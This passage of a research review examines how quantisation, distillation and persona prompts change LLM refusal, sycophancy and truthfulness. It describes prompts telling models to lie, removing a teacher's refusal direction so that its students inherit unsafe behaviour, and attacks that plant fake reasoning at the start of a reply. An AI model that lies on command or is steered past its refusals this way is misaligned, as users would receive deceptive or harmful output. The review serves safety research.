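The personality study tests whether a model's answers about itself match a description it has just read, and the description often nearly gives the answer. For instance, the ISTJ prompt mentions taking pleasure in making everything orderly, and the questionnaire asks about daily to-do lists. A model can pass this test by taking its answers from the description, without behaving any differently in a conversation. The study also includes no harmful requests and no users who insist on false claims.

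Many psychologists dispute the MBTI, partly because it divides traits that vary continuously into two categories. Totals of -1 and +1 give opposite letters, so a change in one answer can change a model's type. A large change in its answers may leave the type as it was, because totals of +1 and +30 give the same letter. Fu and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to other personality frameworks.

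Each count also comes from one deterministic run. The model always picked its most probable option, so the result is repeatable, but a single run can't show how easily a trivial disturbance would have changed it. The study includes no 8-bit builds, which Kaya used to measure this kind of instability. It reports standard errors, but these treat the 16 types as a random sample when they are the complete set. The errors measure how much the result varies between personas, and are of little use for judging whether a build would score the same with slightly different wording.

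The measurements inside the models may be more useful for thinking about safety. At each layer, the researchers calculated how evenly the model spread its probability over the seven answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final answers became more certain with an ENFJ persona, which matches the model's usual type, and less certain with an ISTP persona, which differs from that type in all four letters. This happened at every precision, although the 2-bit build was less stable.

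Hua and colleagues found that quantisation is more likely to change responses that the model was uncertain about. A persona that conflicts with a model's habits could make the model uncertain about more of its responses, so that small rounding errors would change more of them. If refusal works in the same way, such a persona might increase the differences between a quantised model and its original, but it wouldn't determine whether the quantised model became more or less safe. Nobody seems to have measured this for refusals.

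The study also used an artificial method of choosing answers that gives extra weight to an uncertain intermediate layer. As the weight increased, the original Llama 3.1 8B drifted between personality types when it had no persona but stayed ENFJ under the ENFJ persona. Without a persona, the GPTQ build drifted sooner than the original. The AWQ build was fairly stable without a persona but changed under one at higher weights. Ordinary chat programs don't choose answers this way, but the results show that two 4-bit builds of one model can respond differently to the same persona.

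### Models told to lie

A persona that affects truthfulness is closer to the original claim. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested this with instructions such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." This is a persona prompt by the definition used here, though an extreme one.

They tested open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the 16-bit originals with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions and, for some models, 2-bit AQLM versions. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" as true or false. Some statements were negated, some joined two claims with "and" or "or", and a separate set covered common-sense claims.

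With no instruction about honesty, 4-bit rounding made little difference to accuracy on most of these tasks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Build | Correct on simple statements | Correct on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 95.1% | 91.8% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| 2-bit AQLM, one codebook | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| 2-bit AQLM, two codebooks | 68.5% | 49.4% |

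A codebook is a table of values that the program uses to rebuild groups of weights. One of the 2-bit builds was no better than guessing on negated statements. (The paper's table attributes this result to the build with two codebooks, but its text describes that build as the better one.)

The researchers then added a sentence or two that asked the model to be honest, neutral or deceptive. They tried six wordings of each, 18 prompts in total. Honest and neutral wordings gave stable and accurate answers. Deceptive wordings often made models give false answers, and the results varied much more between wordings.

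Fu and colleagues show that quantised models give false answers when prompted to, but not that quantisation makes this more likely. Their abstract calls quantised models "very susceptible" to misleading prompts, which would support the claim about personas only if the originals were less susceptible. They report that deceptive prompts subverted truthful answers at full precision, 4 bits and 2 bits alike. They chart accuracy under each prompt, but give no table of the values and no estimate of whether accuracy fell further in the quantised models than in the originals. Their limitations section leaves the effect of quantisation on susceptibility to deceptive prompts for future work.

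Even a full table would be hard to interpret, because a model that lies on request is following its instructions. Suppose a model normally gets 97% of statements right. If it ignores the instruction to lie, it will score 97%, and if it follows the instruction perfectly, it will score 3%. A build that answers at random will score about 50%. So a 4-bit build with lower accuracy than the original model might just be better at following the prompt, and a 2-bit build with higher accuracy might be too damaged to lie consistently.

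### Do the models still represent the truth when they lie?

To distinguish lying from not knowing, Fu and colleagues recorded the models' activations just before each "true" or "false" answer. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the statement was true. The statements covered six topics. The researchers trained the probe on five and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject.

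In both the original Llama 3.1 8B and its AWQ build, the probe's accuracy rose through the early layers and came close to 100% in the later ones. Accuracy was nearly the same under three deceptive prompts as under an honest one. The model therefore still contained the information needed for a correct answer when it gave a false one, so 4-bit rounding is unlikely to have erased the facts.

The researchers also compared the distance between activations for true and false statements with the variation within each group. By this second measure, the separation was clearest in the original models, and clearer under the honest prompt than under deceptive ones. Rounding may blur the distinction slightly, but this can matter little on simple statements, where the probe is almost always right.

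A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it, so it can't predict how a build will behave under a persona.

The instruction to lie also differs from the personas of concern in the alignment floor study, because it openly asks for false answers, while an enthusiastic or outgoing persona doesn't mention truth. Fu and colleagues note that their deceptive prompts are easy to identify. They suggest testing subtler ones that mention what "some people believe" and ask for the model's opinion, which would be much closer to a test of sycophancy.

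They also used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, without a persona. Llama 3.1 8B chose the best answer 38.6% of the time at 16 bits, 36.5% with AWQ and 36.3% with GPTQ. The two 2-bit builds scored 31.9% and 30.6%. Because the small drop at 4 bits occurs without a persona, a sycophancy test based on the same misconceptions would have to subtract it before attributing any change to a persona.

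### Related evidence on refusal and sycophancy

Some studies measure how prompts change safety behaviour but leave out the comparison with a quantised build. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested nine open models on social situations and unsupported opinions. They presented each item in eight ways, varying how confident or upset the user seemed, for example, or whether the user asked for reassurance. They then calculated a sensitivity score for each item:

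sensitivity = pairs of versions with different labels / all pairs of versions

Eight versions make 28 pairs. If a model is sycophantic in one version and not in the other seven, 7 of the 28 pairs differ, so the score is 0.25. If it is sycophantic in four, 16 pairs differ and the score is 0.57. A model that is sycophantic in all eight versions scores zero, because its behaviour never changes.

Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity and the ordinary sycophancy rate were different properties. Some models agreed with users under almost any wording, while others had a moderate rate but often changed their answers when the wording changed. None of the nine models was a quantised copy of another, and the prompts changed the user's message, not the model's character. The score also shares a weakness with the floor range, since it counts a prompt that reduces sycophancy as instability. But a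 researcher could calculate it for a model and its 4-bit build under different personas, and it would separate a change in the sycophancy rate from a change in sensitivity.

A persona can also make a model more likely to refuse some requests and less likely to refuse others. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with a persona were at first more likely than models without one to follow harmful requests, and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like the models without a persona. Testing a quantised build only with harmful requests would therefore miss the extra refusals of harmless ones. Testing only the first reply might overestimate how long the extra risk lasts. It's unknown whether a quantised build would return to its no-persona behaviour at the same rate as the original model.

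Personas may have less effect on more capable models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models personas based on gender, race, religion and disability and measured how often they refused harmless tasks. The more capable the model, the less the persona affected its refusal rate. They suggest that earlier work overestimated persona effects, which may be partly due to other factors.

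If ability does protect a model from personas, a 4-bit build should resist them almost as well as its original, because it keeps nearly all of the original's ability, and a 2-bit build should resist them less. In the personality study, however, most 2-bit builds barely responded to the persona. Both findings could be true, since one is about refusals and the other about questionnaire answers. But Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared different models, which differ in their training as well as their ability, so their result can't show what happens when quantisation reduces one model's ability.

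## Does distillation weaken safety behaviour?

Distillation often weakens refusal, but the teacher isn't always the cause. In the study that most clearly separates the teacher's effect from that of the training itself, most of the small chat models trained with a teacher on harmless questions then complied with harmful requests more often. In half of the study's comparisons, the same training without a teacher weakened refusal as much.

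Almost all of this evidence concerns refusal, not sycophancy. Its interpretation also depends on whether the student starts as a base model or a chat model, because only a chat model already has refusal behaviour that distillation could weaken.

### How a student can end up less safe

A student may never learn to refuse if a developer trains it from a base model on a teacher's solutions to maths and coding problems, because those data contain few refusals to imitate. The student will probably be less safe than a chat model from the same family, but distillation hasn't removed any safety behaviour. This could explain the results for students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, although no experiment described here isolates this case.

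A student that starts as a chat model can lose its ability to refuse during distillation, because the new training changes weights that also control refusal. If no training example calls for a refusal, the loss doesn't penalise the student for losing this behaviour.

A student can also learn its teacher's failures. A teacher that usually refuses harmful requests will sometimes answer one, and that answer may end up in the student's training data. Some experiments suggest that a teacher with weakened refusal can pass on the weakness even through harmless text.

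*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compares 32 open models, warns that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. Finding out why requires a controlled experiment, because it is hard to separate the possible causes by comparing finished models.

### Training on harmless questions

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into smaller models from the same families (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B). The smaller models were already chat models before distillation, so any drop in refusals was a loss of existing behaviour.

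The training data were 11,435 ordinary instructions with reference answers, from a public collection called Dolly. One asks which percussion instruments are easy to learn. The loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher:

loss = 0.5 × loss on the reference answer + 0.5 × distance from the teacher's probabilities

The distance here is the forward KL divergence, which differs from the distillation loss given earlier only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. As a control, the researchers also trained each student on the reference answers alone.

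Their main interest was the chat template, the set of special markers that tells a chat model who is speaking. They trained some students with the markers and some on plain text, then tested all of them with the markers, as a normal chat program would. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each student fulfilled:

| Student and test | Before training | Chat template, no teacher | Chat template, with teacher | Plain text, with teacher |
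|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on both tests. The losses were smaller on two sets of more direct requests, where compliance rose by 2 to 6 points on AdvBench and 1.5 to 8 points on JailbreakBench.

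For Qwen on both tests, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, training without a teacher weakened safety slightly more than distillation did, so the harmless training alone is enough to explain those losses. The teacher seems to matter most for Llama on HarmBench, where it added 17 points, but this result depends on the distillation objective. When the researchers replaced forward KL with two other objectives, Llama's rate with the chat template was about 26.5%, only 4 points above training without a teacher. With plain text it was about 12.5%, almost the same as before training.

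The teachers may also have been less safe than they look. One of the paper's tables describes them as fine-tuned, and the Llama teacher scored 30.4 on ordinary tasks, against 20.2 for the unmodified 8B chat model. This suggests that the teachers had already been fine-tuned on Dolly. Fine-tuning with the chat template raised the 9B Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the Gemma student learned from a teacher fine-tuned this way, both weakness inherited from the teacher and the student's own forgetting would raise its rate, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

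### Does plain text protect refusal?

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training on plain text and deploying with the usual chat template, because students trained on plain text kept more of their refusals. But these students also appear to have learned less. Gemma's score on ordinary tasks, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.4 to 30.2 after training with the chat template but only to 23.6 after training on plain text. Training that barely changes a model's chat behaviour should also leave its refusals in chat unchanged.

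Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the plain-text Llama student scored lower on ordinary tasks than the Llama trained with the chat template and no teacher, yet complied more often on HarmBench (29.8% against 22.5%). But the student's 29.8% fell to about 12.5% under the other objectives, so their argument rests on the study's least stable result.

The same students look much less safe without the chat markers. On SORRY-Bench in plain text, the plain-text students fulfilled far more requests than the original models did in that format:

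| Student | Original model | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.2% | 50.6% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.9% | 41.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.9% | 57.7% | 54.1% |

Plain-text training therefore seems to have confined much of the damage to a format that the main tests didn't use. That might be acceptable in a hosted product, where the company controls the format, but it is less reassuring for a downloaded model, because anyone can leave the markers out.

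Mixing the two formats helped a little. With half of the examples in each format, Gemma scored 29.6 on ordinary tasks, close to the best result, and fulfilled 38.9% of SORRY-Bench requests instead of 51.4%.

The researchers also gave the teacher and the student different formats. They conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but the evidence for this is thin. Using the chat template only for the student raised compliance by at most 2.3 points in Llama and Gemma, and using it only for the teacher raised it by at most 0.9. The large losses appeared when both used it. The student-only result is puzzling for Gemma, because training with the chat template and no teacher raised compliance by 37 points. A teacher that saw plain text prevented nearly all of that rise. Perhaps its probabilities conflicted with the reference answers, so the student learned less from either.

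### Changes inside the student

Chhabra and Khalili found that quantisation barely moves the refusal direction. Distillation with the chat template moved it much further. Its cosine similarity to the original student's direction fell to 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama, but stayed at 0.97 or above in students trained on plain text. Distillation with the chat template also made harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along this direction, and in Gemma the gap between them halved.

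Part of this shift may be unrelated to refusal. The harmless prompts used to calculate the direction came from Dolly, which was also the training data, so training could change how a student represents those prompts and thereby move the direction. However, in a small test with 40 harmful requests, adding the original refusal direction back reduced compliance in all three plain-text students, which suggests that it still affects their behaviour.

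These experiments have other limits. Every student used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them:

new weights = original weights + B × A

In this study, B and A together hold far fewer numbers than the weights they modify, and training every weight could do more or less damage. Automated judges scored all the replies, but SORRY-Bench and HarmBench used different judges, so changes within one test are more reliable than comparisons between tests. The study covers only general instructions and leaves mathematics, code and reasoning for later work.

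### Training on a teacher's refusals

Adding safety data does not always fix the problem. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach three chat models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. (This is a different group from the one behind the alignment floor study.) They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, trained the three models on its answers, and tested them on 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, some of which were not in the training data.

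The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. All three students were less safe than that to begin with, and in the main run all three got worse:

| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

When the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, the rises in unsafe answers were significant for Gemma and Qwen, with averages of 19.7% and 8.6%, but not for Llama. LoRA doesn't explain the damage, because Gemma still reached 19.8% when the researchers trained all its weights. Small size doesn't fully explain it either, because unsafe answers also rose by 8.4 points in Llama 2 13B and 6.8 points in Gemma 3 12B, though by only 0.9 points in Qwen3 14B.

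Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce one another. First, many of o1-mini's answers were "boundary" cases, which were safe but engaged with a dangerous subject, such as by discussing controversial history or working through an unsafe role-play. A language model classified 33% of the answers this way and 57% as simple refusals. Second, the students may have amplified the teacher's weaknesses. Third, learning a narrow task may have made the students forget some of their earlier training. All three students lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy on school mathematics.

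The last column of the table shows the results of a test of the boundary-answer explanation. With simple refusals only, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training, and Gemma's loss of safety fell by more than half. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, but it doesn't show that boundary answers were the problem, because the filter also removed the tenth of answers that were neither boundary cases nor simple refusals. If some of o1-mini's answers were unsafe, removing those could also have helped.

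The same result makes forgetting less convincing as the main cause, although the researchers consider it the most significant one. Students trained only on simple refusals did about as badly at mathematics as the others, yet two of them became safer. The researchers did not test whether the students had also started refusing harmless requests, and a student that learned to refuse anything resembling its training prompts would score very well on the safety test.

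Some of the increase in Qwen's unsafe replies may come from better language skills. Before training, 87% of its Swahili replies were irrelevant or not proper sentences, and the judge counted these as neither safe nor unsafe. Training cut that share by about ten percentage points, and unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. Qwen may have been just as likely to attempt an unsafe answer before training, but unable to write one.

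Safety can also be built into the distillation method. *SafeSteer* (2026) and *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) do this by adapting on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the replies and the teacher scores them.

### Can harmless answers pass on a teacher's weakness?

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model refuse less by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction from its activations while it generated text. Larger multiples reduced refusals more. They did this with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained a student on each modified teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained a control student on the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts.

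These are the shares of 100 harmful requests that got an unsafe reply:

| Teacher's condition | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Moderately weakened | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strongly weakened | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Most weakened | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The researchers summarise this with a transfer ratio:

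transfer ratio = (student of weakened teacher - student of untouched teacher) / (weakened teacher - untouched teacher)

For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the ratio is (60 - 6) / (92 - 4) = 0.61, so the student took on 61% of the teacher's loss of safety behaviour. Llama's highest reliable ratio was about 0.3, and its students hardly changed until the teacher was badly compromised. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training was stronger, but a comparison of two models can't establish that.

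Distillation on harmless answers raised the rates of students with untouched teachers by only 1 or 2 points, much less than in the study of chat templates. One likely reason is that these students were trained on text from a very similar model, so there was little for training to change. They were also trained for only three passes over at most 1,000 examples, whereas the students in the chat template study were trained for eight passes over 11,435 examples.

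The experiment is small and relies on one automated judge. It also didn't test whether subtracting a random direction of the same size would disturb the teacher's answers enough to harm the student too, an important control that the researchers recommend. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's replies to harmful requests were incoherent, so the Llama result there is less reliable than the one at the next-strongest setting.

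*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents, which are models that act through software tools. Students trained on filtered data still picked up unsafe behaviour. The rate of such behaviour rose by 34.3 points in one setting. In another, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control student whose training data had the same format. The students' general ability changed little, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the problem. Results varied widely between training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

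These experiments show that students can inherit a weakness from their teacher, but not that they amplify it. Whenever König and colleagues measurably weakened the teacher, the student's safety behaviour weakened less than the teacher's. Their teachers were also far more damaged than a normal chat model, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a teacher like o1-mini, with an unsafe rate of 3.1%, could greatly weaken a student's safety behaviour.

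### Students of reasoning models

The largest drop between a well-known model and its distilled relative comes from a comparison of finished products. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on more than 120 models and grouped the results into nine scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | R1 student |
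|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Robustness to unusual text | 79.4 | 10.0 |

The Qwen2.5 14B model distilled from R1 scored 83.0 for safety alignment and 46.3 for jailbreak robustness. The published leaderboard doesn't include the original Qwen2.5 14B, so the size of any loss is unclear.

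Deniz and colleagues call the original models "base" models without stating whether they are the chat versions. The safety score of 96.6 suggests that their Llama was a chat model. They also don't say which version DeepSeek trained to make the student, and the scores would look the same either way. If DeepSeek started from the chat version, distillation removed refusals that the model had. If it started from the raw base model, the student never had Llama's safety training, and the comparison shows what a model is like without it.

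The headline finding of *aiXamine* is that adversarial robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6. This score measures accuracy on language tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, after small changes to the wording. It does not measure refusal. Most of the tasks have two possible answers and the rest have three, so guessing would score far above 2.6. The low score suggests that the student often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. The researchers limited replies to 2,048 tokens by default, and a model that reasons at length may reach that limit before it answers.

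Deniz and colleagues explain the fall differently. They argue that training only on the teacher's text pushes the R1 students to put nearly all their probability on the teacher's exact words, so small changes to a prompt can produce very different answers. This can happen if a student memorises its training examples. But over many examples, the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, including the teacher's uncertainty, so imitation alone doesn't force the student to become overconfident. The leaderboard also includes an R1 student based on Qwen3 8B, which scored 65.6 for adversarial robustness and 88.8 for safety alignment. If all R1 students are trained the same way, the proposed mechanism should have harmed this one too.

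The researchers also compared last-layer activations just before the reply began, using 50 altered movie-review prompts. The average cosine similarity between an R1 student and its original was 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen, meaning the activations were nearly unrelated. Students from another project, Cogito, stayed much closer to their originals, at 0.83 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. The researchers attribute this to Cogito's method, IDA, which also trains the student on its own output.

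Distillation from R1 clearly changed these models a great deal. Activations just before a reply mostly reflect what the model is about to write. An R1 student is about to start reasoning, while the original is about to answer, so a low similarity between their activations is unsurprising. The measurement also used no harmful requests and didn't compare refusal directions, so it can't show whether the student lost the ability to refuse.

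### Is smaller size the real cause?

Students are often smaller than their teachers, but *aiXamine* gives little evidence that small size alone makes models refuse less. Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 97.0, 96.6 and 94.1 for safety alignment, and Gemma 3 scored 93.8 with 1 billion parameters and 92.7 with 27 billion. The 1B Llama also scored 20 points higher than the 70B one for jailbreak robustness, perhaps partly because very small models fail to understand some of the attacks, which include requests written in cipher.

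Size seems to matter more on SORRY-Bench. Before any extra training, Llama 3.2 3B fulfilled 26.7% of the requests and the larger Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled 13.3%. Budathoki and colleagues' figures make it possible to divide the gap between a distilled student and the larger chat model into three parts, in percentage points:

| Source of the gap on SORRY-Bench | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before extra training | +13.5 | +4.0 |
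| Training with the chat template, no teacher | +2.0 | +37.1 |
| Adding the teacher | +2.2 | -1.8 |
| Total | +17.6 | +39.3 |

(The Llama parts differ slightly from the total because of rounding.) The first row includes any other difference between the two models, such as their original safety training. The gap between the distilled student and the larger model is 18 points for Llama and 39 for Gemma. For Llama, most of the gap existed before the student was trained on the new data. For Gemma, nearly all of it came from further training, and the teacher made no clear difference. Someone who compared only the student with the larger model might wrongly attribute the whole gap to distillation.

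## How do distilled models behave under personas?

A persona can make a distilled model much less safe, but it can do the same to an ordinary chat model. Of three relevant studies from 2026, two tested distilled models with personas, and the third tested many models with role-play attacks. None was designed to measure whether distillation makes a persona's effect larger, and their results give little reason to think it does. In one study, a persona that made chat models refuse more had almost no effect on two distilled models.

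### Twenty-five personalities on six models

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 personality profiles using the Big Five traits. Ten profiles make one trait high or low and keep the others average, and ten combine traits, such as high conscientiousness with high agreeableness. Four describe darker characters (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and a mixture). The last is a neutral prompt that tells the model it is a helpful assistant with balanced traits. Most prompts are about 50 words long. The one for low conscientiousness tells the model that it is careless, disorganised and impulsive, and that it should show these traits without mentioning them.

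The researchers put each profile in the system prompt of four standard chat models and sent about 380 harmful requests on subjects from medicine to computer security. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. They also ran a smaller test with 160 requests and ten of the profiles, including the neutral one. This test used two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

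The table gives the share of unsafe replies when the profile was in the system prompt. The averages in the last column for the four standard models are recalculated from the published rates for each persona.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Average of 24 personas | Average of the ten shared profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 21.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 27.5% |
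| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | – | – | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | – | – | 23.3% |

Personas made all four standard models less safe, by 14 to 25 percentage points on average. The control used a neutral system prompt, which makes this a better test than the alignment floor study, where the control had no system prompt.

Li and colleagues report unsafe rates of 15% to 18% for the reasoning models and 17% to 32% for the standard models. The reasoning models' range averages results from system prompts alone with results from prompts that add five harmless example exchanges to the persona, which make unsafe replies less common. With system prompts alone, the rate was 21.5% for the distilled model and 23.3% for QwQ.

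The researchers conclude that reasoning reduces the risk from personas but doesn't remove it. The last column of the table supports this only weakly. On the same ten profiles, the reasoning models were about as safe as Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that doesn't write out its reasoning, and safer than the other three. The comparison is also rough because the reasoning models received fewer requests and, unlike the standard models, generated text with some randomness.

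The study's tables also omit the neutral rates for the two reasoning models, so we can't calculate a persona effect for them. This matters because two standard models that were almost equally safe under the neutral prompt responded differently to personas, which raised the unsafe rate by an average of 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 22 in Qwen3.5 9B.

### Does the reasoning pair isolate distillation?

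The two reasoning models seem a natural pair to compare because they are the same size and both come from the Qwen family, but only one has "distill" in its name. Under system prompts they differ by 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points if we treat the replies as independent. This difference is not clear evidence that personas make the distilled model less safe than the other.

With the harmless examples, the distilled model's unsafe rate was 14.3% and QwQ's was 7.3%, so the examples helped the distilled model less. But they also did little for the two Qwen3.5 models, whose rates fell by only 3 and 6 points, so a weak response to examples isn't limited to distilled models. Gemma's rate fell much further, from 31.6% to 2.8%.

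Comparing DeepSeek's 32B student with QwQ can't isolate the effect of distillation, because the two models could also differ in the amount of safety data, the training method and the source of the examples. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, DeepSeek trained the student from the base version of Qwen2.5 32B, so distillation couldn't have removed refusals learned in chat training. Li and colleagues don't describe how Alibaba trained QwQ. The chat version of Qwen2.5 32B would have been a better comparison for the student, because it was made from the same base model through ordinary post-training.

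Switching personas changed the distilled model's rate of unsafe replies by less than it changed the rates of the four standard models. The distilled model gave unsafe replies 21.5% of the time with the careless profile and 6.3% with the profile that is both conscientious and agreeable, a gap of 15 points. In the standard models, the gap between the same two profiles was 28 to 40 points.

It is not entirely clear which prompts the distilled model's two figures cover. Li and colleagues label them as system-prompt results, but the overall rate in the same table averages both kinds of prompt. Averaging the standard models' rates in the same way gives gaps of 16 to 36 points. On either reading, the distilled model was no more sensitive to the choice between these two personas than any of the standard models. This is only weak evidence against the claim that distillation makes models easier to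 change, because the distilled model also differs from the others in size and origin.

The personas also seem to affect the distilled model's reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues used a program to count sentences that matched certain patterns, such as justifying compliance or recalling a policy. Compared with the neutral prompt, the careless profile produced about 0.9 more justification matches per reasoning trace, and the conscientious and agreeable profile produced about 0.4 fewer. QwQ recalled policies and corrected itself more often than the distilled model did, even though its traces were shorter. Li and colleagues treat these counts as exploratory because phrase matching can easily misclassify sentences.

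### Why do persona rankings agree in one study and not in another?

Li and colleagues ranked the personas by how many unsafe replies each produced and compared the rankings across the four standard models. The rank correlations ran from 0.71 to 0.96, so personas that produced more unsafe replies on one model tended to produce more on the others. The highest correlation was between the two sizes of Qwen3.5, which probably share much of their training. Correlations between models from different companies were 0.71 to 0.76. The researchers report that the two reasoning models broadly kept the same order, but give no correlation for them.

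In the alignment floor study, the correlation between persona effects on Claude and Nova Lite was 0.006. The two studies may disagree largely because they measured different things. Li and colleagues measured only unsafe replies to harmful requests, while Zhang and colleagues pooled five tasks, of which only the sycophancy task concerned safety. There is no obvious reason why a persona's effect on creative ideas should follow the same pattern across models as its effect on refusal.

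The studies also used different personas. Models can easily agree on which persona is more dangerous when the list includes both a psychopath and a warm, cooperative person, but the alignment floor study used milder characters.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Across the five profiles in *Persona Non Grata* that are high in a single Big Five trait, every pair of standard models still agrees to some extent, with rank correlations from about 0.46 to 0.90. Five profiles are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

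Sample size matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues had 20 replies in each cell, so the standard error of a 30% rate is about 10 points. With 380 requests it is a little over 2 points. The effect of this noise on a correlation is roughly:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability in model A × reliability in model B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a model's scores that comes from real differences rather than noise. If the true correlation is 0.75 but the reliabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the expected measured correlation is 0.75 × √(0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.11. Claude's scores barely varied on some tasks, so their reliability was probably low.

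Both measurements can therefore be correct. The larger study is the better guide to harmful requests, and a developer could reasonably use its rankings to decide which personas to test first. Using the rankings for sycophancy would be risky. Gemma gave fewer unsafe replies with the highly agreeable profile than with the neutral prompt (7.0% against 10.7%), but *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found that more agreeable personas made most models more sycophantic.

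Models that rank the personas the same way can also differ in how strongly the personas affect them. The careless profile raised the unsafe rate by 31 points in Gemma and 43 points in Qwen3.5 27B, compared with the neutral prompt. A distilled model could rank the personas exactly as its original does and still be far more or less sensitive to all of them. The rankings also may not hold outside prompts. Some of the personas that were safest when prompted became dangerous when the researchers imposed the same personalities by steering the models' internal activations.

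### Role-play attacks on distilled models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* ranks the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 among the three most vulnerable of 13 model families. This fits the paper's warning about distillation, but the detailed results are more mixed, and most of them involve a type of attack that has little to do with personas.

That attack adds text that imitates the start of a model's reasoning, such as a comment that the question is good and that the model now needs strategies for the harmful goal. The text goes either at the end of the user's request or at the start of the model's reply. The ranking uses whichever attack worked best for each model and dataset, which was usually text in the model's reply. The models distilled from R1 learned by imitating reasoning traces, so they may be especially likely to continue one that has already begun. That would lower their place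 in the ranking, but it wouldn't show how they respond to a character in the system prompt.

The fairest comparison is between Qwen3 8B and its R1 student, because both write out their reasoning. These are the shares of unsafe replies on more than 9,000 prompts from SORRY-Bench:

| Position of the attack text | Qwen3 8B | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's request | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Start of the model's reply | 36.5% | 37.3% |

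The student was clearly safer against text in the request and about equally safe against text in the reply. This is an exception to the general warning about distillation, and the researchers acknowledge that distillation helped against the first attack in both this student and the 32B student.

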